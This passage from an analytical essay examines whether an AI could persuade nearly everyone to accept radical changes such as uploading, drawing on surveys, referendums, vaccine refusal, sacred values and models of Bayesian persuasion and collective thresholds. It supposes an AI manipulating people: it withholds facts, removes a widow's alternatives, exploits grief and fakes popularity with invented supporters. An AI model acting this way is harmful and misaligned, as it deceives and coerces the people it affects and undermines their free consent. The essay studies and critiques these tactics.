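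In the first of these groups, people who were interested in virtual reality or had recently felt depressed were more likely to accept. In the second, people with supportive relationships were more likely to accept, perhaps because they had more to lose by staying behind. Weijers tested many traits without correcting for the number of tests, so some of these patterns may be due to chance. If they are real, people who at first stay out of the machine because of their friendships could be among the quickest to enter once their friends have.

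In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) made the two lives equally pleasant, and 73 of 81 people told the stranger to choose reality. The survey had no option for "it makes no difference", but only one of the 73 said in their explanation that they would have chosen that option. Rowland concludes that many people value both reality and pleasure and will give up some of one for enough of the other. Stevenson (2018), in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being*, also treats the answers as calculations about trade-offs. In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) now gives risk aversion a role alongside status quo bias.

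An AI that controlled people's circumstances could change many of the things these surveys varied. It could make the machine more enjoyable, win over someone's friends first, or wait until a generation had grown up partly inside it. If people would act as they answered, this could raise support from a small minority to a majority without a better argument. But people who say yes on a questionnaire don't have to go through with it, and about a third still said no even in the scenario where their friends had gone.

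### What people think of uploading

People may also doubt that they would survive uploading. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 54% thought that replacing someone's brain with a digital copy would kill them, and only 27% thought the person would survive. Asked whether they would choose immortality if they could, 45% said yes and 41% said no, so an AI couldn't assume that even immortality would appeal to everyone.

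The main research on ordinary people's attitudes comes from the psychologist Michael Laakasuo and his colleagues. In 2018 they published four studies in which about 950 participants read about a scientist transferring his mind out of his body and judged whether this was morally acceptable. People who cared strongly about purity or were easily disgusted by sexual matters condemned it more. People who feared death or knew a lot of science fiction approved of it more. A later study, *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, links approval to people's sense of meaning in life and their beliefs about an afterlife.

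These studies measured moral approval, not willingness to go, and people may approve of something they would never want to do themselves. The studies do suggest that people would refuse for different reasons. More information might reassure someone who doubts that the copy would be her, but it would do much less for someone who finds the idea unclean. The link with science fiction could mean that familiarity makes people more willing, in which case an AI could wait for the idea to become familiar. It could also mean that people who already like such ideas read more science fiction.

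### When nearly everyone has agreed

Populations have occasionally agreed almost unanimously to a large political change. In 1905 Norway's parliament declared the country's union with Sweden over, and Sweden insisted on proof that Norwegians wanted this. That August, 368,208 men voted to leave and 184 voted against. Women couldn't vote, so campaigners collected nearly 250,000 of their signatures in support.

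Icelanders voted in 1944 on ending their union with Denmark. Iceland had governed itself for decades and had run its own foreign policy since Germany occupied Denmark in 1940.

| Vote | Turnout | In favour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Norway, August 1905: end the union with Sweden | 85% | 99.95% |
| Norway, November 1905: invite a Danish prince to be king | 75% | 79% |
| Iceland, 1944: end the union with Denmark | 98% | 99.5% |
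| Falkland Islands, 2013: remain a British territory | 92% | 99.8% |

Norwegians and Icelanders had wanted independence for a long time, and most had made up their minds before they voted, so a brilliant campaign doesn't explain these results. In Norway's second vote, held the same year with mostly the same voters, people disagreed about having a king, and support fell to 79%. Leaving the union also required little of ordinary voters, who kept the same homes and jobs.

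The figures also leave out the roughly 15% of eligible Norwegian men who didn't vote in August, and nobody knows how many of them objected. A vote near 100% isn't always a sign of consent, either. In April 1938, a month after German troops entered Austria, official figures gave 99.7% support for union with Germany.

So nearly everyone can consent to a change if it gives them something they already want and requires little from each of them. An AI could get this level of consent by finding such a change. It would need a good understanding of what people want, but not much ability to alter what they want.

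### Vaccination and its refusers

Benefits alone don't secure near-unanimity, as Covid vaccination shows. The vaccines were free and greatly reduced the risk of death, and governments, doctors and employers urged people to take them. In December 2020, KFF, a health research organisation, found that 39% of American adults wanted to wait and see how the vaccine worked for others, and 15% said they would definitely not take it. A year later, the first group had almost disappeared, but the second was still about 15%.

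The people who waited were responding to evidence as millions of others took the vaccine safely. The firm refusers saw the same evidence, but many distrusted the people presenting it, and someone who thinks a government is lying won't believe another government study. The theory of epistemic vigilance predicts this behavior.

Correcting a false belief doesn't always change a person's decision. In a 2014 study, Brendan Nyhan and his colleagues showed American parents information refuting the claim that the measles vaccine causes autism. Fewer parents then believed the claim. But among those with the most negative views of vaccines, the share likely to vaccinate a future child fell from 70% to 45%. Later studies have mostly not found such backfires, so this case may be unusual. Still, the reason a person gives for refusing may not be the one holding her back.

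Vaccination is an imperfect model for persuasion by AI. Public health campaigns use the same few messages for everyone, and opponents campaign against them. Costello and colleagues' conversations about conspiracy theories suggest that a patient AI, answering each person's own evidence, could win over some of the refusers. But a vaccine takes a minute and leaves life otherwise unchanged, so a proposal to give up one's body would probably meet more firm refusal than vaccination does.

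### Offering a better bargain

To win agreement, an AI doesn't have to change how people see an offer if it can improve the offer itself. Suppose a woman with severe arthritis loves her house and has refused for years to move, despite every argument about the merits of another town. Then a clinic there begins curing arthritis in the town's residents, and she decides to move. Her values haven't changed. She still loves the house, but being able to walk matters more to her.

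People accept a bargain when they think they will gain more than they lose. Suppose a change would make four neighbours lose 10, 20, 40 and 80 units of whatever they care about. You could win over three of them with an offer worth 50, and all four with an offer worth 100, without knowing anything about their personalities. An AI that could cure diseases or make people rich might therefore need little psychology to win their consent. About nine in ten American adults now own a smartphone, which almost none of them had in 2006, and most bought one because it was useful.

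Smartphones also spread because people could try one and go back to their old phone. Someone offered a cure can watch what happens to the neighbour who takes it. Uploading can't be checked this way, because even if the uploaded neighbour says she feels wonderful, a copy that wasn't really her would say the same. Here the AI still has to persuade people that the benefit is real, so it needs their trust.

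In real experiments, payments get more people to agree, but not almost everyone. In Sweden in 2021, researchers offered people about $24 to get a Covid vaccination, and the share vaccinated within a month rose by 4.2 percentage points, from about 72%. In an American study of payments for joining a medical trial, roughly 22% of people agreed to join without payment and 47% agreed for $500. A superintelligence could offer far more than $500, so these figures are weak evidence about how many people payment could persuade at most.

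Bargains and persuasion also work together. In 2025, a man who wrote a newsletter for a play-money betting site invited its users to persuade him to settle a bet as "yes", after promising to try very hard to settle it as "no". At the start he would have given them a 20% chance of succeeding. He gave in a month later, after they had pledged about $4,000 to charity and one persistent user had told him how much the outcome would mean in a side-bet with his son. The writer thought money worked far better in combination with other methods. However, he had volunteered for the game and had little to lose by giving in.

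### When a better offer makes things worse

Some people refuse to trade certain values for any amount of money or other ordinary goods, and naming a price makes them angry. The psychologist Philip Tetlock calls such values sacred. He and his colleagues asked people to judge a hospital manager who had to decide whether to pay a million dollars for an operation to save a boy called Johnny. People condemned the manager if he refused to pay. Even when he paid, they thought worse of him if he had taken a long time to decide, because a decent person shouldn't have needed to think about it. When he had to choose between saving Johnny and saving another sick boy, they thought better of him if he took a long time.

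In a 2007 study, Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues asked Israeli settlers, Palestinian refugees and Palestinian students to judge hypothetical peace deals. Each deal required their own side to give up something important, such as land or the right of refugees to return, and some versions added a large material benefit. Among people who treated the issue as sacred, the benefit increased anger and support for violence, but their opposition softened when the other side also gave up something it held sacred. Among people who didn't treat the issue as sacred, the material benefit reduced opposition.

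New issues can become sacred quite quickly. In a 2010 study, Morteza Dehghani and colleagues found the same reaction among a small minority of Iranians to material offers over their country's nuclear programme, even though the programme had no ancient religious meaning. An AI's proposal to change human life could easily become such an issue, especially since concerns about purity already predict opposition to uploading. *The shallow of your smile*, a paper on voice-altering technology, mentions similar findings for sex robots.

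An AI that understood sacred values would know not to offer these people money. It could look for a deal in which their opponents also gave up something sacred, since hypothetical deals of that kind reduced opposition in the 2007 study. Tetlock also found that people often accept a forbidden trade once someone describes it differently, for example as a way to save other lives. So a skilful description may get people to compromise on some of the values they call sacred. Nobody has shown that this works for all such values, and the studies measured reactions to imagined deals, which people can reject without facing any consequences.

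### Whether it would count as consent

Even if an AI got nearly everyone to agree, through argument, bargaining or both, their consent might still be invalid. A good offer doesn't make consent invalid just because it is hard to refuse. The woman with arthritis knows what she is giving up and what she will get. Manipulation is more troubling, and philosophers disagree about what it is.

In Robert Noggle's 1996 account, you manipulate someone when you try to move her beliefs, desires or emotions away from what you yourself think is right, for instance by trying to make her more afraid than you think the danger deserves. In 2019, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum instead defined manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weak points in how people decide.

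Suppose a widow is considering a permanent move into a virtual world. The AI that runs it tells her, truthfully, that 94% of the people who moved say they are happier. It doesn't mention that it alters everyone's mood on arrival. Both accounts count this as manipulation. The AI expects her to form a belief it knows is misleading, and she doesn't know that it has left anything out. If it had told her that it was making the case for moving, and sent her to someone who would make the case against, she could have allowed for its bias.

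The two accounts differ when an AI hides something to keep a person's judgement accurate. Suppose one transfer in ten million fails horribly, and the AI doesn't describe the failure to the widow because it expects her to give it too much weight. On Noggle's account this isn't manipulation, since the AI is trying to keep her fear at the level it thinks correct. On the other account it probably is, because the AI is secretly working around a weakness in her judgement. The second account seems the better guide for dealing with a superintelligence, because Noggle's test depends on what the AI really believes. The widow can't check that, but she can at least demand to know everything the AI has left out.

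Suppose the AI says nothing misleading but runs the services in her town. It closes the library, cancels the bus and gives her friends discounts to move away. She becomes lonely and decides to follow them. Neither account fits this case well. Her beliefs are true and her loneliness is a reasonable response to an empty town, so none of Noggle's levers is in the wrong place. She may not know that the AI planned this, but it hasn't exploited a flaw in her reasoning.

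The AI has done something closer to coercion, because it has taken away the good alternatives she used to have. Lars's case in the novel raises the same problem. If the AI had instead left the town alone and made its offer on the evening of her husband's funeral, knowing that her grief would distort her judgement, that would be manipulation on both accounts.

A practical test is to tell the person what the AI did and why, give her time, and ask again before anything permanent happens. If she still agrees, the trick probably made no difference. This works quite well when the AI persuaded her by selecting facts, because someone can supply the missing ones. It fails for the widow in the empty town, who may learn the whole story and still say yes because staying is still miserable. Someone would have to bring back the bus, the library and her friends to find out what she would have chosen freely.

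Asking her after the move would be useless, because people in Nozick's machine don't remember choosing it, and a system that sets its residents' moods can make them approve.

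## What reaching almost everyone would take

Even if people could validly accept a proposal, some would never hear of it, some wouldn't listen, some would say no, and some would agree and then change their minds. Nobody has yet used AI to try to persuade a whole population, but simple models can at least show how well an AI would have to do. Each of the four models below rests on assumptions that may be wrong.

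### Losing people at each stage

Suppose an AI wants everyone in a town to agree to some change. It has to reach them, get them to engage with what it says and accept the proposal, and keep them persuaded until the change takes effect. If 90% of the people who reach each of these four stages get through it, 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%, remain at the end. To finish with 95% of the town, the AI needs to keep about 98.7% at every stage. To finish with 99.9%, it can lose only about one person in 4,000 at each stage.

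Studies of AI conversations lose far more people than this. In *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026), Italian adults talked with a language model once a week for four weeks in spring 2025 about climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics. Of the 2,644 people who registered, 814 (31%) finished all four conversations, which is equivalent to losing about a quarter of the remaining people every week. But the task was tedious. Participants filled in personality questionnaires each week and had to open with at least 50 words, and the researchers told the model never to let them change the subject. An assistant that people enjoyed using would presumably keep more of them.

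People who won't chat with an AI may still read a message from it. In the British experiments of 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message when GPT-4o wrote both, and 52% more persuasive with GPT-4.5, so a message alone may still have about two-thirds of the effect. But a more persuasive AI isn't necessarily better at reaching people in the first place. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that many platforms check who their users are, and they expect these checks to become stricter as AI improves.

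Multiplying the percentages gives the right answer only if each one applies to the people who got through the earlier stages. Researchers usually measure the stages in separate groups, such as acceptance among paid volunteers and engagement among people who see an advertisement. If each of the four obstacles would stop 10% of the town, the result could be anywhere from 60%, if each stops different people, to 90%, if they all stop the same people. The model also includes only one attempt, although someone who ignores the AI in spring might listen in autumn or hear about the proposal from a neighbour.

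### Trying again

In the contests with skilled humans, 48% of the people who opposed a proposal supported it after one conversation with an AI. Suppose the AI won over 48% of the remaining opponents in each further conversation. After five conversations, it would have won over about 96% of the original opponents (1 − 0.52⁵).

Suppose instead that one opponent in five is a holdout, and that each conversation wins over 60% of the others who still disagree. The first conversation again wins over 48% of opponents (60% of 80%). But five conversations win over only 79%, and no number of conversations can win over more than 80%.

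It might also be possible to persuade everyone, but very hard to persuade many people. In the last column of the table, each opponent has a fixed chance of being persuaded by any one conversation, and these chances are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. The share still opposed after *n* conversations is then 1/(*n* + 1).

| Conversations | Everyone has a 48% chance | One in five never agrees; the rest have a 60% chance | Chances spread evenly from 0 to 100% |
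| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 48% | 48% | 50% |
| 2 | 73% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 96% | 79% | 83% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 80% | 91% |
| 100 | Practically 100% | 80% | 99% |

All three columns start at about the same value, so the average result of one conversation can't show whether near-universal persuasion is possible. A second conversation would win over 48% of the remaining opponents if everyone had the same chance of being persuaded, but only 37% if one in five were a holdout. Researchers could detect that difference with a few hundred people, but they would need several more conversations to tell holdouts from people who are merely very hard to persuade.

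A person who isn't persuaded in one conversation is probably more likely than average to resist in the next. The human persuaders in the same contests won over between 24% and 34% of opponents. If the outcome of each conversation were also independent of earlier ones, ten conversations with even the least persuasive group would win over about 94%. But most people have argued about politics with a relative more than ten times, and few families have ended up in agreement. This is partly because the effects of persuasion fade and people hear arguments from the other side, but those probably don't explain all of it.

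People may also become more resistant between conversations. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that brief warnings gave some protection to people who then talked with an AI, which in most cases argued against their existing view. Someone who has already met a persuasive AI, or whose friends have, may have had a similar warning. But an AI that remembers why someone refused could do better next time.

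The Italian study may offer some evidence on this. It recorded how much people thought each of the four conversations had changed their opinion, and Carrillo and colleagues have published the data. But everyone talked with an AI, so there is no comparison group. The final data also cover only people who kept coming back, and holdouts may well have been among the first to leave.

Fading would make near-universal agreement much harder to reach. In the British experiments, about 40% of the average effect was left after a month. As a rough equivalent, suppose that 40% of the people an AI wins over still agree a month later and that the others go back to being ordinary opponents. If *a* is the share of opponents each conversation wins over and *k* is the share of supporters who last until the next one, support just after a conversation levels off at

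*a* / (1 − *k*(1 − *a*))

If conversations are monthly and each one has a 48% chance of persuading any given opponent, support levels off at 61% just after each conversation. If one in five opponents is a holdout, applying the formula to the rest gives 57% of all opponents. The two results are close because persuasion fades between conversations. Just before the next conversation, support has fallen to about 24% in the first case and 23% in the second.

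More frequent conversations give people less time to change their minds. If the effect fades at a steady rate, weekly conversations raise the two levels to 83% and 71%, and daily ones to 97% and 78%. These figures are probably too high, because much of the effect may fade in the first few days. For a permanent change that happens as soon as someone agrees, the 96% and 79% in the table apply again.

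### Listeners who reason perfectly

The repetition model ignores whether the proposal is good. *Bayesian Persuasion*, by the economists Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), studies how much a persuader can influence listeners who reason perfectly and know what the persuader wants. In their main example, a prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty, and she convicts if she thinks the probability of guilt is at least 50%. The prosecutor decides which tests to run and which witnesses to call, but must report the results truthfully.

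Of 100 such defendants, 30 are guilty. With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone, and with a perfect one she convicts the 30. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Anyone it incriminates is then as likely to be guilty as innocent, so the judge convicts all 60, even though she knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation. Her decisions are no more accurate than if she had acquitted everyone. She would have judged 70 cases correctly then, and she judges 70 correctly now, with 30 correct convictions and 40 correct acquittals.

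The same reasoning limits any persuader. Suppose a woman thinks a change would be good for her with probability *p*, and agrees only if that probability reaches *t*. Evidence can raise or lower her belief, but averaged over everything the evidence might show, her belief has to stay at *p*. If she expected the evidence to raise it, she should have raised it already. Now suppose she ends up agreeing with probability *q*. Her belief is at least *t* whenever she agrees and at least 0 whenever she doesn't, so its average is at least *q* × *t*. That average is *p*, which means that when *p* is below *t*,

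probability of agreement ≤ *p* / *t*

In the judge's case, *p* is 0.3 and *t* is 0.5, so the limit is 60%. For a radical change, *p* is probably lower and *t* higher. If *p* is 0.05 and *t* is 0.9, the limit is about 6%. A *t* of 0.9 is reasonable for someone who would lose nine times as much from a bad change as she would gain from a good one.

A more intelligent persuader can't raise this limit. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that no way of communicating, including lying or hiding evidence, works better for the persuader than the best policy of honest disclosure, because listeners who reason perfectly would allow for the lies.

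However, the limit applies to the listener's chance of agreeing before anyone knows whether the change is good. When the change is good, an AI using the best policy persuades her every time, just as the prosecutor's investigation incriminates every guilty defendant. If 1,000 proposals each had a 5% chance of being good and *t* were 0.9, the AI would recommend all 50 good ones and five or six of the 950 bad ones (fewer than 1%), and people would accept everything it recommended.

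An AI may therefore expect to succeed when its listeners expect it to fail. Alonso and Câmara, in *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, study persuaders and listeners who start with different beliefs. If an AI is already 90% sure that a change is good, it can expect this policy to win agreement at least 90% of the time, while a listener who starts out only 5% sure would expect it to win agreement about 6% of the time.

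What the 6% means for a population depends on the change. If uploading preserves either everyone's mind or nobody's, and everyone starts with the same beliefs and sees the same evidence, there is a 6% chance that everyone agrees and a 94% chance that nobody does. If the change suits some people and not others, and nobody knows in advance whom it suits, about 6% of people agree. Kamenica and Gentzkow give the example of a car salesman who honestly tells some customers that a car isn't right for them, which makes the others more likely to believe him. An AI that wants everyone to agree can't gain trust this way, because people learn nothing from a recommendation it would give to anybody.

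The best policy also leaves no margin for error. If the judge's starting belief is 25%, not the 30% the prosecutor assumes, his evidence raises her belief to only 44%, and he gets no convictions. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) studies a prosecutor who doesn't know the judge's starting belief. Robertson finds that when a judge minds a wrongful conviction more than she values a just verdict, the prosecutor can still gain, but only if he doesn't underestimate how much she minds it. An AI addressing a whole population would have to satisfy its most sceptical members with a single message, or study people well enough to give each of them different evidence.

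Real persuaders can get past the limit in several ways, because real people don't meet the model's conditions:

- People may misjudge the persuader. If they think an AI recommends only good changes when it actually recommends all of them, they will accept every one. Their mistake may come to light if they can watch how earlier changes turned out, but not before a first permanent one.
- Their attention is limited. A perfect reasoner who hears 37 claims for a proposal and none against would ask what the AI had left out. An ordinary listener may judge only by what she has heard.
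- Their preferences can change. Someone who comes to enjoy virtual worlds may count as good a life she would once have called a disaster.
- The persuader can pay them. Suppose a woman would gain 1 unit from a good change and lose 9 from a bad one. A payment worth 4 would leave her 5 better off or 5 worse off, which lowers her *t* to 0.5 and raises the limit from 6% to 10%. A payment worth 8.5 would get her to agree with no evidence at all.

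Kamenica and Gentzkow deliberately exclude payments and anything else that changes what the listener gets from her choice. Kamenica (2019) treats offering incentives and making an action easier as ways of influencing people that are separate from persuasion. An AI able to cure diseases would have many ways to do both.

The model can also overestimate how easily people are persuaded. Under its assumptions, everyone accepts a change that really is good if the AI can produce evidence strong enough to meet their standard. But for people who distrust the source, as many firm refusers of Covid vaccines did, the chance of agreement may be well below *p*/*t* even when the proposal is honest and good.

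### When people wait for one another

Kamenica and Gentzkow's results are hard to extend to people who care about each other's choices and receive private messages. A radical change could easily involve both. In the experience machine surveys, acceptance was much higher when family and friends had already entered the machine. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) offers a simple way to think about such cases. It gives each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person does.

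Imagine 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before they join. One person has a threshold of 0, another has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, the person with a threshold of 1 joins, and the riot grows one person at a time until all 100 are rioting. If the person with a threshold of 1 is replaced by someone with a threshold of 2, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody joins.

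The two crowds are almost identical, but Granovetter imagines newspapers describing the first as a crowd of radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a lone troublemaker. Similarly, near-unanimous agreement to a change wouldn't show that most people had wanted it beforehand, and a campaign that won over almost nobody might have spread to almost everyone if one more person had joined.

This could help a persuader a lot. In the stalled crowd, an AI that talks any one of the 99 bystanders into joining gets the other 98 as well. But the same effect helps anyone trying to prevent a riot, since making one person slightly more cautious is enough to stop the first crowd. A rival AI that knew people's thresholds could stop a riot as easily as the persuader could start one.

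The effect also appears when thresholds are less neatly arranged. Granovetter considered 100 people whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. As he increased the standard deviation, the number of rioters rose gradually to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of about 12.2.

Applying his method to small changes in the average threshold shows that the same change can affect two crowds very differently. With a standard deviation of 12, about four people riot when the average is 25, but nearly everyone does when it is 24.5. With a standard deviation of 8, the same half-point drop has almost no effect, and the average would have to fall by about 7 points before nearly everyone rioted. The small shifts that experiments measure could therefore move almost everyone or almost no one, depending on how thresholds are distributed, which nobody has measured for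 any radical change.

Chance also affects whether a crowd riots. Suppose that a large city has equal numbers of people at every threshold from 0 to 99, and that crowds of 100 form at random. Granovetter calculates that 37% of these crowds contain nobody willing to start, and another 14% contain one such person but nobody willing to go second, so about half the crowds end with one rioter at most. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in what individuals do makes the outcome depend less on who happens to be in the crowd. In a stalled crowd, one person who joins on impulse can lead everyone else to join. Over decades, a persuader would benefit from many such impulsive acts without having to cause them.

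The basic model assumes that everyone sees what everyone else does and gives it equal weight, but people pay more attention to their friends. Granovetter gives the example of a man who will join a riot once half the crowd has. So far 48 of the 100 people have joined, including 15 of his 20 friends. If each friend counts double, the count becomes 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, and he joins. When Granovetter's team added friendships to simulations of the crowd that had all rioted without them, the most common result was a single rioter, because giving some people extra weight broke the chain of people joining one after another.

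People also respond to what they see, even when it is misleading. An AI could make a change look more popular than it was by choosing which news people heard about their friends, or by filling a forum with invented supporters. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) tested something similar. People rated an AI persuader as more persuasive when another AI agent gave in to it than when that agent held out. But neither group's ratings differed clearly from those of a control group, and the study measured ratings rather than decisions.

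Granovetter gives people who would never join a riot a threshold of 100%. They stay out themselves, and they can also stop others from joining. Suppose a crowd of 1,000 has ten people at each threshold from 0% to 99%, so that everyone would join. Then suppose two of every ten become people who never will. The eight people still at 0% start, but nobody follows because they make up only 0.8% of the crowd and the next group needs 1%. An AI could restart the riot by directly persuading the 160 people with the highest thresholds below 100%. The other 632 would then join one group at a time, but the 200 who never join would still stay out.
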